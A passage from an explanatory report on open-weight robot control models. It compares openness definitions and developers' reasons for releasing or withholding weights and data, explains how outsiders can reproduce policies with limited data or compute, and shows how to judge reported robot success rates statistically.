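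The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, treats openness as pass or fail. Version 1.0 of its *Open Source AI Definition* (October 2024) requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system.

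| Framework | MolmoAct 2 | Praxis-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solaiman's gradient | Downloadable on 5 May, fully open from 28 May | Staged release in September, downloadable from 11 November |
| Model Openness Framework | Class II if the code includes pretraining; Class I also requires intermediate checkpoints | Class III at most |
| Open Source AI Definition | Passes on data; the result depends on the pretraining code and the licences | Fails, because the release omits the pretraining code |

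Praxis-1 has a clearer licence than MolmoAct 2 but ranks lower on all three measures. A permissive licence lets people use the published parts as they like, but it doesn't mean that more parts are published. Runway accurately calls Praxis-1 open-weight.

The Open Source Initiative does not require developers to publish training data that they have no right to share. Its defenders argue that otherwise nobody could make open-source AI from medical records. Critics reply that a description can't replace the data, because nobody can find errors in the data by reading a description of it. Both arguments apply to recordings from private homes. The critics' case is stronger for robots, because a description of 7,200 hours of home recordings helps only people who can afford to record something similar.

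All three frameworks came from debates about AI in general, mostly about language and image models. None requires the release of camera positions, controller gains or a calibration procedure. A policy could get the highest grade in each and still fail on another laboratory's robot for the reasons in the previous section.

Developers and journalists often use "open source" loosely. INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University, calls its SPEAR-1 model both "open-weight" and "open-source" on the same web page, without naming a licence or offering the training data. In a separate announcement, it uses only "open-weight". Physical Intelligence titled its π0 announcement "Open Sourcing π0", although the release left out the company's recordings and the pretraining code. TechNode also applied the term to Xiaomi's model in a headline.

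A laboratory that takes the label "open source" literally may plan to retrain a model, then find that only fine-tuning is possible. The label is not always used carelessly, since the code in these repositories may well be open source in the ordinary sense, and the phrase is familiar.

### Why developers publish

Developers often give reasons for publishing, but these may not be their main ones. Physical Intelligence wrote in 2025 that the hardest problems were still ahead and that robotics researchers would need to work together. It hoped that π0 would lead to new uses and larger public datasets, and it asked users for feedback to guide its own work. Nvidia similarly argues, in a joint announcement with Hugging Face, that the cost of data, models and computing holds robotics back and that sharing them would speed it up. The history of Open X-Embodiment supports this argument where data is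 concerned.

Independent testing is the best evidence that publishing weights is useful. Ai2 says that open robotics improves when researchers can evaluate models for themselves, and Runway says that hardware developers should be able to inspect a model as well as run it. Hwang, Ide and their colleagues could run the simulated tests in the previous section because the weights were public. Nobody outside Google and its chosen testers could have run the same tests on Gemini Robotics when it was announced.

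Publishing also brings users. Ai2 (2026) reported in its June newsletter that people had downloaded MolmoAct 2 and its associated files more than 400,000 times since 5 May. Download counts can overstate use, because one person can download many files and may never connect a robot. Comparisons in other researchers' work are a better sign of a model's influence. 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* (2026), a Chinese business article on Physical Intelligence's new service, notes that research papers often use π0 and π0.5 as strong baselines.

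Releasing weights also lets competitors test a company's model on tasks of their choosing and publish the results. Ai2, Runway, Xiaomi and INSAIT all published comparisons with Physical Intelligence's downloadable models, and most of them reported better results for their own. Companies have an obvious incentive to avoid such tests by withholding their weights, although no developer named here gives this as a reason.

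Hardware sales are another inferred motive. Nvidia sells the processors that train robot policies and the computers that run them on the robot, so a free model can increase demand for its products. Runway says Praxis-1 works without modification on a range of Nvidia hardware, from data-centre processors to Jetson Thor, a computer that fits inside a robot. Makers of robot arms may benefit too. I2RT Robotics donated arms that Ai2 used in some of its tests, though Ai2 says I2RT had no role in developing the model or designing the evaluations. MolmoAct 2 works on a pair of I2RT's YAM arms without further training, which gives laboratories a reason to buy them.

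Some developers make an explicit national argument for open models. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) presents open weights as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI for robots, and Nvidia said in its 1 December announcement that its open models advance the country's technology leadership. INSAIT stresses that SPEAR-1 was made in Europe.

Anyone making this argument has to explain how a country gains from a file that its rivals can also download. Apache 2.0 does not restrict use by nationality, and Chinese companies have published capable policies of their own. Runway answers that American hardware developers lack flexibility and control, which open models would give them. The benefit would then come from faster adoption at home or from foreign companies building on American tools, but Runway gives no measurements of either effect.

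### Why developers withhold

Companies explain what they keep private less often than what they publish, so most of the reasons below rest on inference.

Cost is a plausible reason to keep data private. The unnamed industry expert quoted earlier put recording and preparation at about 600 to 800 yuan an hour combined. At that price, Xiaomi's 7,200 hours of robot data from homes would have cost 4.3 to 5.8 million yuan, and access to real homes probably raised the true figure. This is a modest sum for a company of Xiaomi's size, which suggests that the time and organisation needed to collect the data protect Xiaomi from competitors more than the expense does. A university group would find even the lower figure prohibitive.

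Customer rights are better documented, at least for the industry as a whole. Jayaraj describes contract restrictions, and the 钛媒体 article lists data compliance and customers' demands for private installations among the obstacles to selling robot models. Physical Intelligence's partners use its models in commercial kitchens, on a dairy and on a wheel loader. Recordings of this work could reveal a customer's methods or show its staff. Whether the company may publish any of them depends on agreements that outsiders haven't seen.

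Recordings from homes raise privacy concerns. Xiaomi's robots tidied sofas, sorted shoe cabinets and put away kitchenware in real homes, and their cameras would have recorded the rooms around them. Xiaomi does not discuss publishing this footage or give privacy as a reason for withholding it. Nvidia has published 100,000 hours of first-person video of people, so release on a large scale is possible. A developer releasing similar video needs consent that covers publication and should first remove faces, documents and addresses.

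Publishing a model's weights may expose training footage that the developer has kept private. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues recovered recognisable training photographs from image generators. They did not test robot policies, and a VLA that outputs only joint positions cannot output images directly. A world action model predicts images as well as actions, so its developer should test whether it reproduces training footage before publishing the weights.

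The evidence for a commercial motive is circumstantial but strong. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reported in October that the company was seeking at least $1 billion from investors. It had launched its hosted service two weeks earlier. A company in that position has good reason to charge for its best models. In the launch announcement, Physical Intelligence gives other reasons, saying that the service spares customers the work of running their own training systems and shows the company how to improve its models. These reasons are compatible with a commercial motive, and all of them would lead to the same decision.

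Free models from large companies can also weaken the case for secrecy. Huxiu argues that GR00T 2 and general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are both putting competitive pressure on robotics start-ups. It expects the start-ups' remaining advantage to be in engineering for precise manipulation, touch and fast reactions. If that's right, a start-up gains little from keeping an ordinary base model secret and may do better to publish it and sell the engineering. The data behind a specialised skill would still be worth keeping private.

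Safety was one stated reason for delaying at least one release by about two months. Runway gave Praxis-1 to partners in September and said that testing it on different robots and in different places before the public launch would check both its effectiveness and its safety. Runway then released the weights to everyone, so it evidently did not regard safety as a reason to keep them private. When a company does keep its weights private, outsiders can't tell from that decision alone whether it fears misuse or competition.

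### Deciding part by part

Each reason for withholding applies to only some parts of a release. Privacy and customer contracts can justify withholding recordings, but rarely the inference code or the gripper convention. Fear of misuse applies mainly to the weights and the tools for adapting them. The cost of data is no reason to withhold the logs of failed trials, which a developer has to record anyway to calculate a success rate. A developer with a good reason to withhold one part should therefore consider the others separately.

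The decision to publish action statistics is easy once the weights are public, because the weights are hard to use without them. For the quantile method described earlier, the statistics are two numbers for each dimension of movement, so they don't show what anyone's home looks like and reveal little to a competitor. The decision to publish fine-tuning code is harder, because the code helps a hospital laboratory and someone with harmful plans in the same way.

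Developers who can't publish a whole dataset can release a sample, as Tencent did, or list the public datasets in the mixture with the proportion of each. They can also collect a separate dataset to publish, in a place where everyone has agreed to it. Ai2's tabletop recordings avoid many of the problems of home footage but show a narrower range of scenes.

The order of publication matters because a developer can't recall a file once others have copied it. Starting with a hosted model or a few partners gives the developer time to find faults before deciding what else to release. But outsiders have to trust the developer's account in the meantime, and a promised release may arrive late or under an unexpected licence. A developer who plans to publish in stages can reduce that uncertainty with a dated inventory that marks each part as available, promised or withheld, and explains why any part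 is withheld.

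## Reproducing a policy when data or compute is withheld

When a developer withholds part of a release, outsiders can still test some of its claims, but which ones depends on what is missing. Even when the data is public, some teams can't afford to train on it.

### What outsiders can test

| What an outsider has | Claims they can test | Claims they can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and video only | Whether the method works on their own data and robot | Anything about the developer's own policy, including its success rate |
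| Weights and the code to run them | The checkpoint's success rate, its speed, and how well it copes with new objects, cameras and wording | Why it performs well, and whether the test scenes were absent from its training data |
| Weights and fine-tuning code | Also how many demonstrations a new task needs, and whether another checkpoint does better with the same ones | Which part of the pretraining produced the advantage |
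| Data and training code, but too little compute | What the data contains, whether test scenes appear in it, and how small models trained on it behave | Whether the full recipe produces the published checkpoint |

A video proves only that a robot completed the task at least once, in a scene the developer chose. Other researchers can try the method in the paper, but if their version fails, they can't tell whether the method is weak or the paper left something out.

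Unpublished weights also leave gaps in other people's comparisons. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) introduces an action tokenizer of the same kind as Physical Intelligence's FAST. The paper leaves out one rival, FASTer, because it had no public weights, and another, VQ-BeT, because nobody had released a version trained across robots on the scale of FAST. A direct comparison, the paper says, would "conflate 'tokenizer' with 'training corpus'". The paper does compare its tokenizer with the public FAST file. This comparison shows which file works better, but it can't fully separate the method from the data either, because FAST's training data is unpublished.

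A laboratory that has the weights can test a model in its own scenes instead of relying on the developer's, as Fang and colleagues did in the apple test. They could check that the objects were absent from their own model's training data, but nobody outside Physical Intelligence can check the private recordings used to train π0.5. This uncertainty matters little here, because familiar objects would have helped π0.5, and it still scored lower. If π0.5 had scored higher, the result would have been much harder to interpret.

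Fine-tuning code allows a fairer comparison because two checkpoints can be trained on the same demonstrations. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on their own dataset for the SO-100, a low-cost arm, and compared it with MolmoAct2 on five tasks. MolmoAct2 scored 56.7% and π0 45.3%, with partial credit for unfinished attempts. But MolmoAct2 had already been trained on that dataset in two earlier stages, where the dataset made up 30% of the robot examples. The gap therefore reflects this extra training as well as any difference in design.

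*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) has a cleaner design because it changed only the weights of the backbone, the vision-language model inside the policy. The action network, its starting values, the demonstrations, the optimiser and the training budget stayed the same. The paper's own backbone, VLAct, scored 7.6 to 21.4 percentage points higher than the alternatives. Any team with public weights can copy this design.

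The choice of action network still matters. When the same researchers pretrained a backbone with a single type of action network, it did well with that type and poorly with two others. An outsider who attaches a different network to a public backbone may get a low score and wrongly blame the checkpoint.

### Memory and computing time

The compute needed to reproduce a policy depends mostly on how many weights have to change. Jayaraj quotes openpi's memory requirements, and Fang and colleagues give the processor time for each stage of their training.

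| Step | Published requirement | Suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Running an openpi model | More than 8 GB of graphics memory | A consumer graphics card |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 22.5 GB | A consumer card with 24 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 70 GB | A data-centre processor with 80 GB |
| Fine-tuning MolmoAct2 for one of its main robots | 1,152 to 2,304 processor-hours | 32 or 64 H100s for 36 hours |
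| Pretraining MolmoAct2 and adding its action expert | 8,064 processor-hours | 64 H100s for just over five days |

Full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory because it stores a gradient, and usually two running averages, for every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each large matrix. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million weights. With a typical setting, LoRA replaces the update to that matrix with the product of two thin matrices with 65,536 weights in total, or 1.6% as many.

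A small group can afford full fine-tuning if it can rent one data-centre GPU. In *Don't Throw Away the Tail*, Kwon, Park and colleagues (2026) updated every weight of π0.5 on one recent Nvidia GPU, the B200, then ran the policy on one consumer graphics card. A group that can only afford LoRA shouldn't treat a lower score as evidence against a result the developer got with full fine-tuning, because the training methods differ.

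Pretraining budgets are harder to compare because policies start from different stages of model training. MolmoAct2's figures leave out its underlying vision-language model, whereas Toyota Research Institute's *VLA Foundry* describes a policy whose developers also trained its 1.2-billion-parameter language model on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token, that stage alone took about 7 × 10²¹ calculations. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ a second would need about 5,000 hours.

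Developers also run experiments to choose their settings, and a budget for the final run doesn't include them. A team repeating a published recipe skips most of these experiments, but a team rebuilding a model from a vague description has to redo many of them.

### Rebuilding a tokenizer

Ai2's rebuilt tokenizer follows the same steps as FAST. It describes one second of robot motion as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. Most robot motion is smooth, so the fast components are usually small enough to round to zero. Byte-pair encoding, a compression method that language models also use, then gives common sequences of rounded values their own tokens. Ai2's version has a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens.

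The data matters most in the last step, because it determines which sequences count as common. Fang and colleagues didn't have the original mixture, so they had to choose their own. The three robots they most wanted to control each supplied 30% of the movement sequences, and three older public datasets supplied the remaining 10%. Most of the sequences give joint positions, but the older datasets describe relative movements of the gripper, so the tokenizer learned both. Ai2 released the training recipe on 28 May 2026.

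The new tokenizer works well enough to train MolmoAct2, so the published description of FAST was sufficient to build a usable equivalent. If the two tokenizers performed differently on some robot, the training data would be an obvious possible cause, but only Physical Intelligence could check.

### Rebuilding whole policies

Toyota's researchers had an advantage that most teams lack, because they set out to match their own closed policy, LBM, which has 566 million parameters. For *VLA Foundry*, they trained a language model from scratch, taught it to interpret images, and then added an action network. They used demonstrations of 42 simulated tasks and 361 real ones, and compared four models on 16 simulated tasks.

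The abstract describes the from-scratch model as "on par" with LBM, which is true of a version trained only on simulated demonstrations. The version trained on both simulated and real demonstrations came last. The best model scored 23 percentage points higher than LBM, but its backbone was Qwen3-VL. Alibaba has published Qwen3-VL's weights without the training data, so outsiders can't retrain the backbone of the most successful open replacement.

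The project was a rebuild rather than a retraining because too much had changed. LBM had a different action network, used more cameras than the new policy, and was also trained on Open X-Embodiment and on recordings made with hand-held grippers. Matching LBM's score shows that Toyota's new software can produce a policy of similar quality, but not which parts of LBM's design and training data mattered.

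*VLA Foundry* compares models trained on simulated demonstrations, real demonstrations and both, using the same amount of compute for each. It doesn't compare open data with closed data. The model trained only on real demonstrations almost never succeeded, as the researchers expected, because the tests took place in simulation. The model trained only on simulated demonstrations did best. The researchers suggest that the combined model may have needed more training or may have had to divide its capacity between two kinds of scene.

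Outsiders can't repeat the comparison with LBM exactly, because Toyota ran it in a closed version of its simulator. The public version differs enough to change scores substantially. Exact retraining is also hard, because the image dataset is partly web links that stop working over time. Toyota provides download instructions for the processed simulation data, so the simulation-only model is the most practical one to retrain.

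VLAct's developers set out to compete with industrial models using only open data and 16 graphics processors, rather than to copy a particular closed model. They froze the vision encoder and the lower half of the language model during robot training to preserve what both had learned from the web. They also trained three types of action network at once so that the backbone wouldn't become too specialised for any one of them.

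RoboCasa-GR1 is a simulated benchmark with a humanoid that was absent from VLAct's robot pretraining. After fine-tuning on 20% of the benchmark's demonstrations, VLAct succeeded in 49.5% of trials, while Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 47.6% after fine-tuning on all the demonstrations. On RoboDojo, a harder benchmark, VLAct ranked sixth of 35 policies with a success rate of 7.6%.

These results show that a team can match one industrial model on one benchmark without private robot data. They don't show that Nvidia's data was unnecessary for GR00T, because the two models also differ in their backbones and training methods. The evidence about VLAct's method is stronger because it comes from the comparisons that changed only the backbone.

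*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a finding from earlier projects that robot policies improve steadily as developers pretrain them on more first-person video of people. Ma and colleagues used a world action model and five public datasets. They started with about 104,000 hours of video and removed sections with hidden hands, unreliable motion estimates or long pauses, which left 50,000 hours. Internet video from one dataset, HumanNet, makes up about four-fifths of the total.

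The model learned to predict both the video and the movement of the hands, and then learned to control a robot from 50 demonstrations per task. On four real tasks with a changed tablecloth or lighting, it succeeded in 67.5% of 40 trials. The same model without the human video succeeded in 2.5%. In simulation, success in unfamiliar scenes rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of hours:

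success rate = *a* + *b* log₁₀(hours).

In the first version of the model, each tenfold increase in video added about 16 percentage points when the backgrounds were new and 10 when the lighting, clutter and table height also changed.

This supports the general finding, but it can't confirm the results of any earlier project, such as Dyna-2, which reports scaling to a million hours. Ma and colleagues' own work is much easier to check. They released the video corpus, the filtering and pretraining code, the checkpoints and the simulated tests, so a well-funded laboratory could retrain the human-video model. One comparison has a small gap because 71.5 of the 5,000 hours in its largest robot dataset were recorded in the team's own laboratory.

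### Smaller training runs

Teams that can't afford the full training can train on less data, but the results can be misleading. Ma and colleagues showed this by training the same model on amounts of data ranging from 100 to 50,000 hours. The table gives success rates for the second version of their model, which predicts future video before choosing its actions.

| Human video used in pretraining | None | 100 hours | 5,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
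|---|---|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds | 29.2% | 49.1% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| Fully randomised scenes | 7.7% | 21.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |

In scenes like those in the demonstrations, success stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% as the amount of human video grew from 100 to 50,000 hours, and it was 87.9% with none. A team that ran only this easy test would conclude that the extra video was useless.

A small training run can also produce the wrong ranking of two data sources. With 100 hours of data, pretraining on robot recordings gave slightly better results in unfamiliar scenes than pretraining on human video. From 500 hours upwards, human video was better, and 1,000 hours of it beat 5,000 hours of robot data. A laboratory that compared the two at 100 hours could have spent its budget on the wrong kind of recording.

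Several small runs are more useful than one because their results can be extrapolated to a larger run. For fully randomised scenes, a straight line through the 100-hour and 5,000-hour results predicts 38.5% at 50,000 hours, and the actual figure was 42.9%. For new backgrounds, the same calculation predicts 70.2%, and the actual figure was 73.2%. Errors of three or four points are tolerable for deciding whether a larger run is worth the money, but too large for confirming a developer's exact score.

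The runs differed in batch size as well as data. Ma and colleagues processed 512 examples per training step with the smallest dataset and 8,192 with the largest, because small datasets stop being useful sooner and further training can make the policy worse. Over the same number of steps, the run with the largest dataset processed 16 times as many examples. Some of the improvement may come from this extra computation, and anyone repeating the experiment with less data needs to use the batch size Ma and colleagues used for that amount of data.

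Using a weaker backbone to save money is risky for the same reason. Training on many tasks instead of one made Toyota's from-scratch model worse but improved the model with the Qwen3-VL backbone. A team that tested multi-task training only on the from-scratch model would have rejected a method that works well on a stronger one.

### Intermediate checkpoints and data samples

An intermediate checkpoint lets outsiders repeat only the last part of training. Ai2 has released MolmoAct2's weights from the end of pretraining. Starting there, a team could add the action expert and fine-tune for the Franka arm in about 3,500 processor-hours instead of 9,200. Toyota released its language model and its vision-language model for the same purpose.

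The shortcut leaves everything before the checkpoint untested. If test scenes had leaked into the pretraining data, every policy trained from that checkpoint would have the same unfair advantage, and repeating the later stages would appear to confirm the original score.

Researchers can also use a series of checkpoints to see how developers chose the one they reported. Fang and colleagues planned 50,000 training updates for the LIBERO benchmark but used the checkpoint from 40,000, which performed best. In their scaling experiments, Ma and colleagues chose the best checkpoint separately for familiar and unfamiliar scenes, so the figures for one training run may come from different checkpoints. A team that retrains either model and tests only the final checkpoint will probably get somewhat lower scores, even without making a mistake.

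Data samples have a similar problem, because results depend on how the sample was chosen. Ma and colleagues drew two 100-hour samples from the same 5,000-hour collection, one covering 62 tasks in 222 scenes and the other covering all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes, with much less data for each. When they enlarged both samples in steps, performance rose more steeply in the series that started with few tasks and added more as it grew.

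Anyone extrapolating from a developer's sample therefore needs to know whether it is a random slice or a few complete tasks. A random slice represents the full dataset better, but may make additional hours of data look less valuable than they are. A sample of the tidiest recordings would be misleading about both the dataset's contents and the value of more data. The developer can prevent much of this by publishing the selection rule and the number of tasks and scenes in the full dataset.

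A developer could show that a test scene is absent from the unpublished part of a dataset, without publishing any recordings, by letting an outside auditor search the full dataset for particular objects or rooms.

### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers that omit its checklist on reproducibility and ethics, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a good reason. *Lift, See, Act* (Ge, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reprints the checklist with the authors' answers.

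The fourth item covers whether a paper discloses the information needed to reproduce its main results, whether or not it comes with code and data. Under the guidance, access to closed models may be restricted, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". The path can be a dataset, a checkpoint, access to a hosted model or detailed instructions.

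This wording treats a checkpoint, instructions and a hosted model as alternatives, although they provide very different kinds of evidence. Others can re-run the tests if they have the checkpoint, but with instructions alone they can only rebuild the model. They can test a hosted model only as long as the company keeps that version available. The guidance mentions hosting for large language models, but testing a hosted robot policy also requires the right robot.

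The fifth item covers open access to data and code. Authors may answer "no", and reviewers can't reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. In a paper on pretraining robot policies on human video, Ge and colleagues answered "yes" to the fourth item and "no" to the fifth. They had not released their code or processed data at submission, but promised to release the code.

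Another item covers the computing resources used for each experiment and the total for the project, including failed or preliminary runs that the paper leaves out. If authors answered fully, outsiders would have a much better idea of how much compute a rebuild requires.

### A paper that withholds its robot data

Kwon and colleagues' paper makes some of its results easy to check and others impossible. It addresses a common inefficiency: a policy may predict 50 actions, but the robot carries out only 15 before discarding the rest and getting a new prediction. Kwon and colleagues let the robot continue for as long as the predicted motion stays smooth.

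They measure smoothness by adding up the changes in velocity after the usual stopping point. If *h* is the usual number of actions and *vⱼ* is the velocity at step *j*, the total at step *k* is

*cₖ* = ‖*vₕ₊₁* − *vₕ*‖ + … + ‖*vₖ* − *vₖ₋₁*‖.

The robot stops and takes new images before this total exceeds a set threshold. The method needs no training and can work with any policy that predicts actions in chunks.

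In simulation, the researchers applied their method to public checkpoints of four policies. On the LIBERO benchmark, π0.5 needed 21.9 predictions per attempt instead of 32.4, and its success rate rose from 96.9% to 97.9%. The researchers say they are releasing their code, so an outsider with a graphics card can re-run these experiments and check every number.

For the real-robot experiments, however, Kwon and colleagues state that the robot data and fine-tuned weights "will not be released". They give no reason in their reproducibility statement, but they point readers to a description of the data collection and fine-tuning. They recorded 424 demonstrations of eight tasks on a YAM arm and fine-tuned π0.5 on them. The policy succeeded in 72 of 80 trials with the usual method and in 77 with the new one, while the average number of predictions fell from 48.3 to 34.0.

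That description is good. It includes the camera models and positions, the joint speed limit, the number of training steps, the batch size and the number of actions per prediction. Someone with the same type of arm could record about 53 demonstrations per task and rebuild the experiment. The rebuilt experiment would fairly test the main claim, that the method makes fewer predictions without reducing success, because that claim compares one checkpoint with itself.

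Another laboratory that rebuilt the policy couldn't test the figure of 72 out of 80 or explain oddities in the original results, since its own demonstrations would produce a different policy. In one task, placing a football on a plate, the new method saved almost no predictions, and the average attempt took 17.4 seconds instead of 14.4. The laboratory could use the original checkpoint to investigate whether this was chance or a weakness of the method, and if it also had the demonstrations, it could compare object positions in training and testing.

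This paper would probably pass under the NeurIPS wording, because other researchers could check its simulated results directly and its real-world results by rebuilding the system.

### Is a description enough?

The best argument for accepting a description is that rebuilding a policy can be a more demanding test than re-running it. A second team that uses the same checkpoint inherits its flaws, including any overlap between training and test scenes. If the team instead records its own data and gets a similar improvement, the finding applies beyond one laboratory. Ai2's tokenizer shows that a good description can be enough to build a working equivalent. Accepting descriptions also allows companies to publish research based on recordings they have no right to share.

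The main objection is that a failed rebuild proves very little. The original claim may be wrong, or the second team may have had worse data or missed a detail the first team thought too minor to mention. Ma and colleagues measured the effect of one such detail. They pretrained two models on the same 1,000 hours of human video. For one model, they first converted all hand movements to the camera's frame of reference and aligned the wrist axes across datasets. In scenes with new backgrounds, that model succeeded in 52.2% of trials and the other in 43.2%. Someone rebuilding the model from a paper that omitted this step could lose nine percentage points without knowing why.

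Rebuilding can also take more resources than a laboratory has. Many laboratories could record 424 demonstrations on one robot arm, but almost none could match the 100,000 hours of data used to train Xiaomi's model, even if the company described its method carefully.

Much of the disagreement goes away when each kind of claim has its own standard for what to release. A description with code is enough for a method that others can apply to public checkpoints, as in Kwon and colleagues' simulations. A claim that one kind of data works better than another requires releasing the data, or at least running a controlled comparison on a public part of it. A success rate on a real robot requires releasing the checkpoint or giving someone other than the developer access to it.

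## Checking reported success rates

Anyone with the checkpoint and a suitable robot can repeat a developer's test, but they still have to decide how many trials to run and what the result means. Ai2 reports that MolmoAct 2 put a small red cube in the centre of a roll of tape in 93.3% of attempts, or 14 out of 15. One more failure would have lowered the figure to 86.7%.

### What 15 trials can show

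The true success rate is the share of attempts that would succeed if the test went on forever under the same conditions. Fifteen trials give only a rough estimate, and a 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The exact method sets the lower end at the true rate that would produce a result this good or better only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end at the true rate that would produce a result this bad or worse only 2.5% of the time.

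A policy with true success rate *p* succeeds 15 times in a row with probability *p*¹⁵. After 15 successes in 15 trials, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* for which this probability is 0.025, or about 0.78. After 14 successes, it is the value of *p* for which the probability of at least 14 successes, 15*p*¹⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁵, is 0.025, or about 0.68.

| MolmoAct 2 task | Successes in 15 trials | Reported rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
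|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on plate | 15 | 100% | 78% to 100% |
| Cube in tape roll | 14 | 93.3% | 68% to 99.8% |
| Knife in box | 14 | 93.3% | 68% to 99.8% |
| Pipette in tray | 13 | 86.7% | 60% to 98% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the four tasks by difficulty. Ai2 also reports 62% on a fifth task, moving several objects into a bowl. That can't be the share of complete successes in 15 trials, because 9 successes would be 60% and 10 would be 66.7%. Partial credit for each object would explain it, but Ai2 doesn't explain in the announcement how it calculated the figure.

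Claims of high reliability need long tests. A policy has to succeed 72 times in a row before the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate passes 95%, and 368 times in a row before it passes 99%. At two minutes per trial, including the time to reset the scene, 368 trials would take about 12 hours.

Small tests can still reveal large differences. On the apple task, π0.5 failed 5 of its 15 trials and the other policy never failed. If the two policies were equally good, all five failures would fall on the same one only about 4% of the time. That is just below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but Ai2 tested five tasks, and five separate tests at that threshold have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

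MolmoAct 2 did better than π0.5 on every task, with an average success rate of 87.1% against 45.2%. Chance can't plausibly explain a 42-point gap over 75 combined trials per policy, although Ai2's choice of tasks and scenes might.

An interval of this kind describes only one checkpoint. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team, 2025) points out that training is random too, so a second run on the same data would produce different weights and perhaps a different success rate. The paper acknowledges that its own intervals leave this variation out because measuring it would cost too much. The omission matters a great deal to someone who plans to retrain the model or copy the method, but hardly at all to someone who plans to download the tested checkpoint.

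### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose that one policy has a true success rate of 80% and another 90%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each policy needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

trials. Here that is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or roughly 200 per policy. The number falls quickly as the gap widens. About 30 trials each are enough to tell 60% from 90%, while telling 90% from 95% takes about 430.

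Few laboratories run that many trials on real robots. The Toyota team ran 50 for each task, policy and set of conditions, which it says is more than is standard. With 50 trials per policy, a researcher would detect a difference between success rates of 80% and 90% less than a third of the time. The team therefore tried to choose tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time, which left room for them to score higher or lower, and it pooled results across tasks. It warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

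Running 20 trials and then adding more if the difference isn't yet significant makes a false positive more likely, because each extra test is another chance to get one. If someone applies an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches, the risk of declaring a difference between two identical policies rises to about 14%.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test that lets researchers check results repeatedly as trials proceed. The researcher first sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable rate of false positives. Before the trials begin, software calculates which combinations of successes would justify stopping at each point, spreading the permitted risk of a false positive evenly over the planned trials. The researcher compares the running totals with these limits after every pair of trials.

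In one experiment, one policy folded a towel in 56% of 50 trials and another in 92% of 50. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials per policy with the maximum set at 50, or after 23 with it set at 500, so allowing for a much longer test added only four trials per policy. When two policies scored 68% and 76% at putting a carrot on a plate, STEP reached no conclusion after 100 trials each. By the formula above, a gap of that size would need about 490 trials per policy.

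Readers of a release usually can't tell whether a developer stopped testing when the success rate looked good. The developer can remove most of this doubt by stating the planned number of trials and the stopping rule in writing before the test.

### Blinding, order and reset conditions

A comparison of two policies is biased if one gets easier trials, however many trials are run. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting positions. Both policies always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from another. Their overall success rates were 72% and 80%, but an evaluator who happened to use the easy positions more often for one policy could have found a large difference.

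Test conditions also change over time. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the researchers retested one of these policies from four of the same positions. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from those positions before the reorganisation, but it failed all eight afterwards. If they had tested a competing policy only after the reorganisation, they might have wrongly concluded that it was worse.

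The Toyota team's procedure deals with both problems. The evaluator sets up one starting scene, runs every policy on it in random order, and resets the scene after each run, so a change in daylight or a loosening gripper affects all the policies about equally. To reset the scene accurately, the evaluator watches the live camera image overlaid on a picture of the intended scene and moves the objects until the two match.

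The evaluator also doesn't know which policy is running, which matters because people have to judge many outcomes by eye. Three of Kress-Gazit's team once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate while putting the cup down, and tip it over. Two called the attempt a failure and one called it a success. An evaluator who hopes the new policy will win can resolve such cases in its favour without noticing. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing a detailed definition of success before the test and having someone other than its author apply it. They also recommend that the people who recorded the demonstrations take no part in the evaluation, because those people know how to arrange a scene to suit the robot.

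### Partial credit

Counting only complete successes discards information about which step of a task needs improvement. One of Kress-Gazit's policies had to pick up two spatulas, flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. It completed the whole task in 4 of 23 trials, or 17%. It flipped the pancake every time but usually failed to lift it afterwards.

The Toyota team calculated partial credit as the fraction of milestones a policy reached. On five long tasks with real robots, its pretrained and fine-tuned policy beat a policy trained from scratch on two tasks by success rate and on four by partial credit. Few attempts succeeded completely, so the difference was easier to see in partial credit.

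Partial credit can also make a weak policy look useful. If the five steps recorded for the pancake task counted equally, the policy that got the pancake onto the plate in 17% of trials would score 68%. Reports should therefore state whether a score such as 0.51 or 68% is a success rate. If it isn't, the binomial intervals above don't apply.

Milestones are also harder to score than overall success. When a second group checked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 trials in the Toyota study, it disagreed with 2.3% of the verdicts on overall success and 6.3% of the answers to individual questions.

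### Is Praxis-1's lead real?

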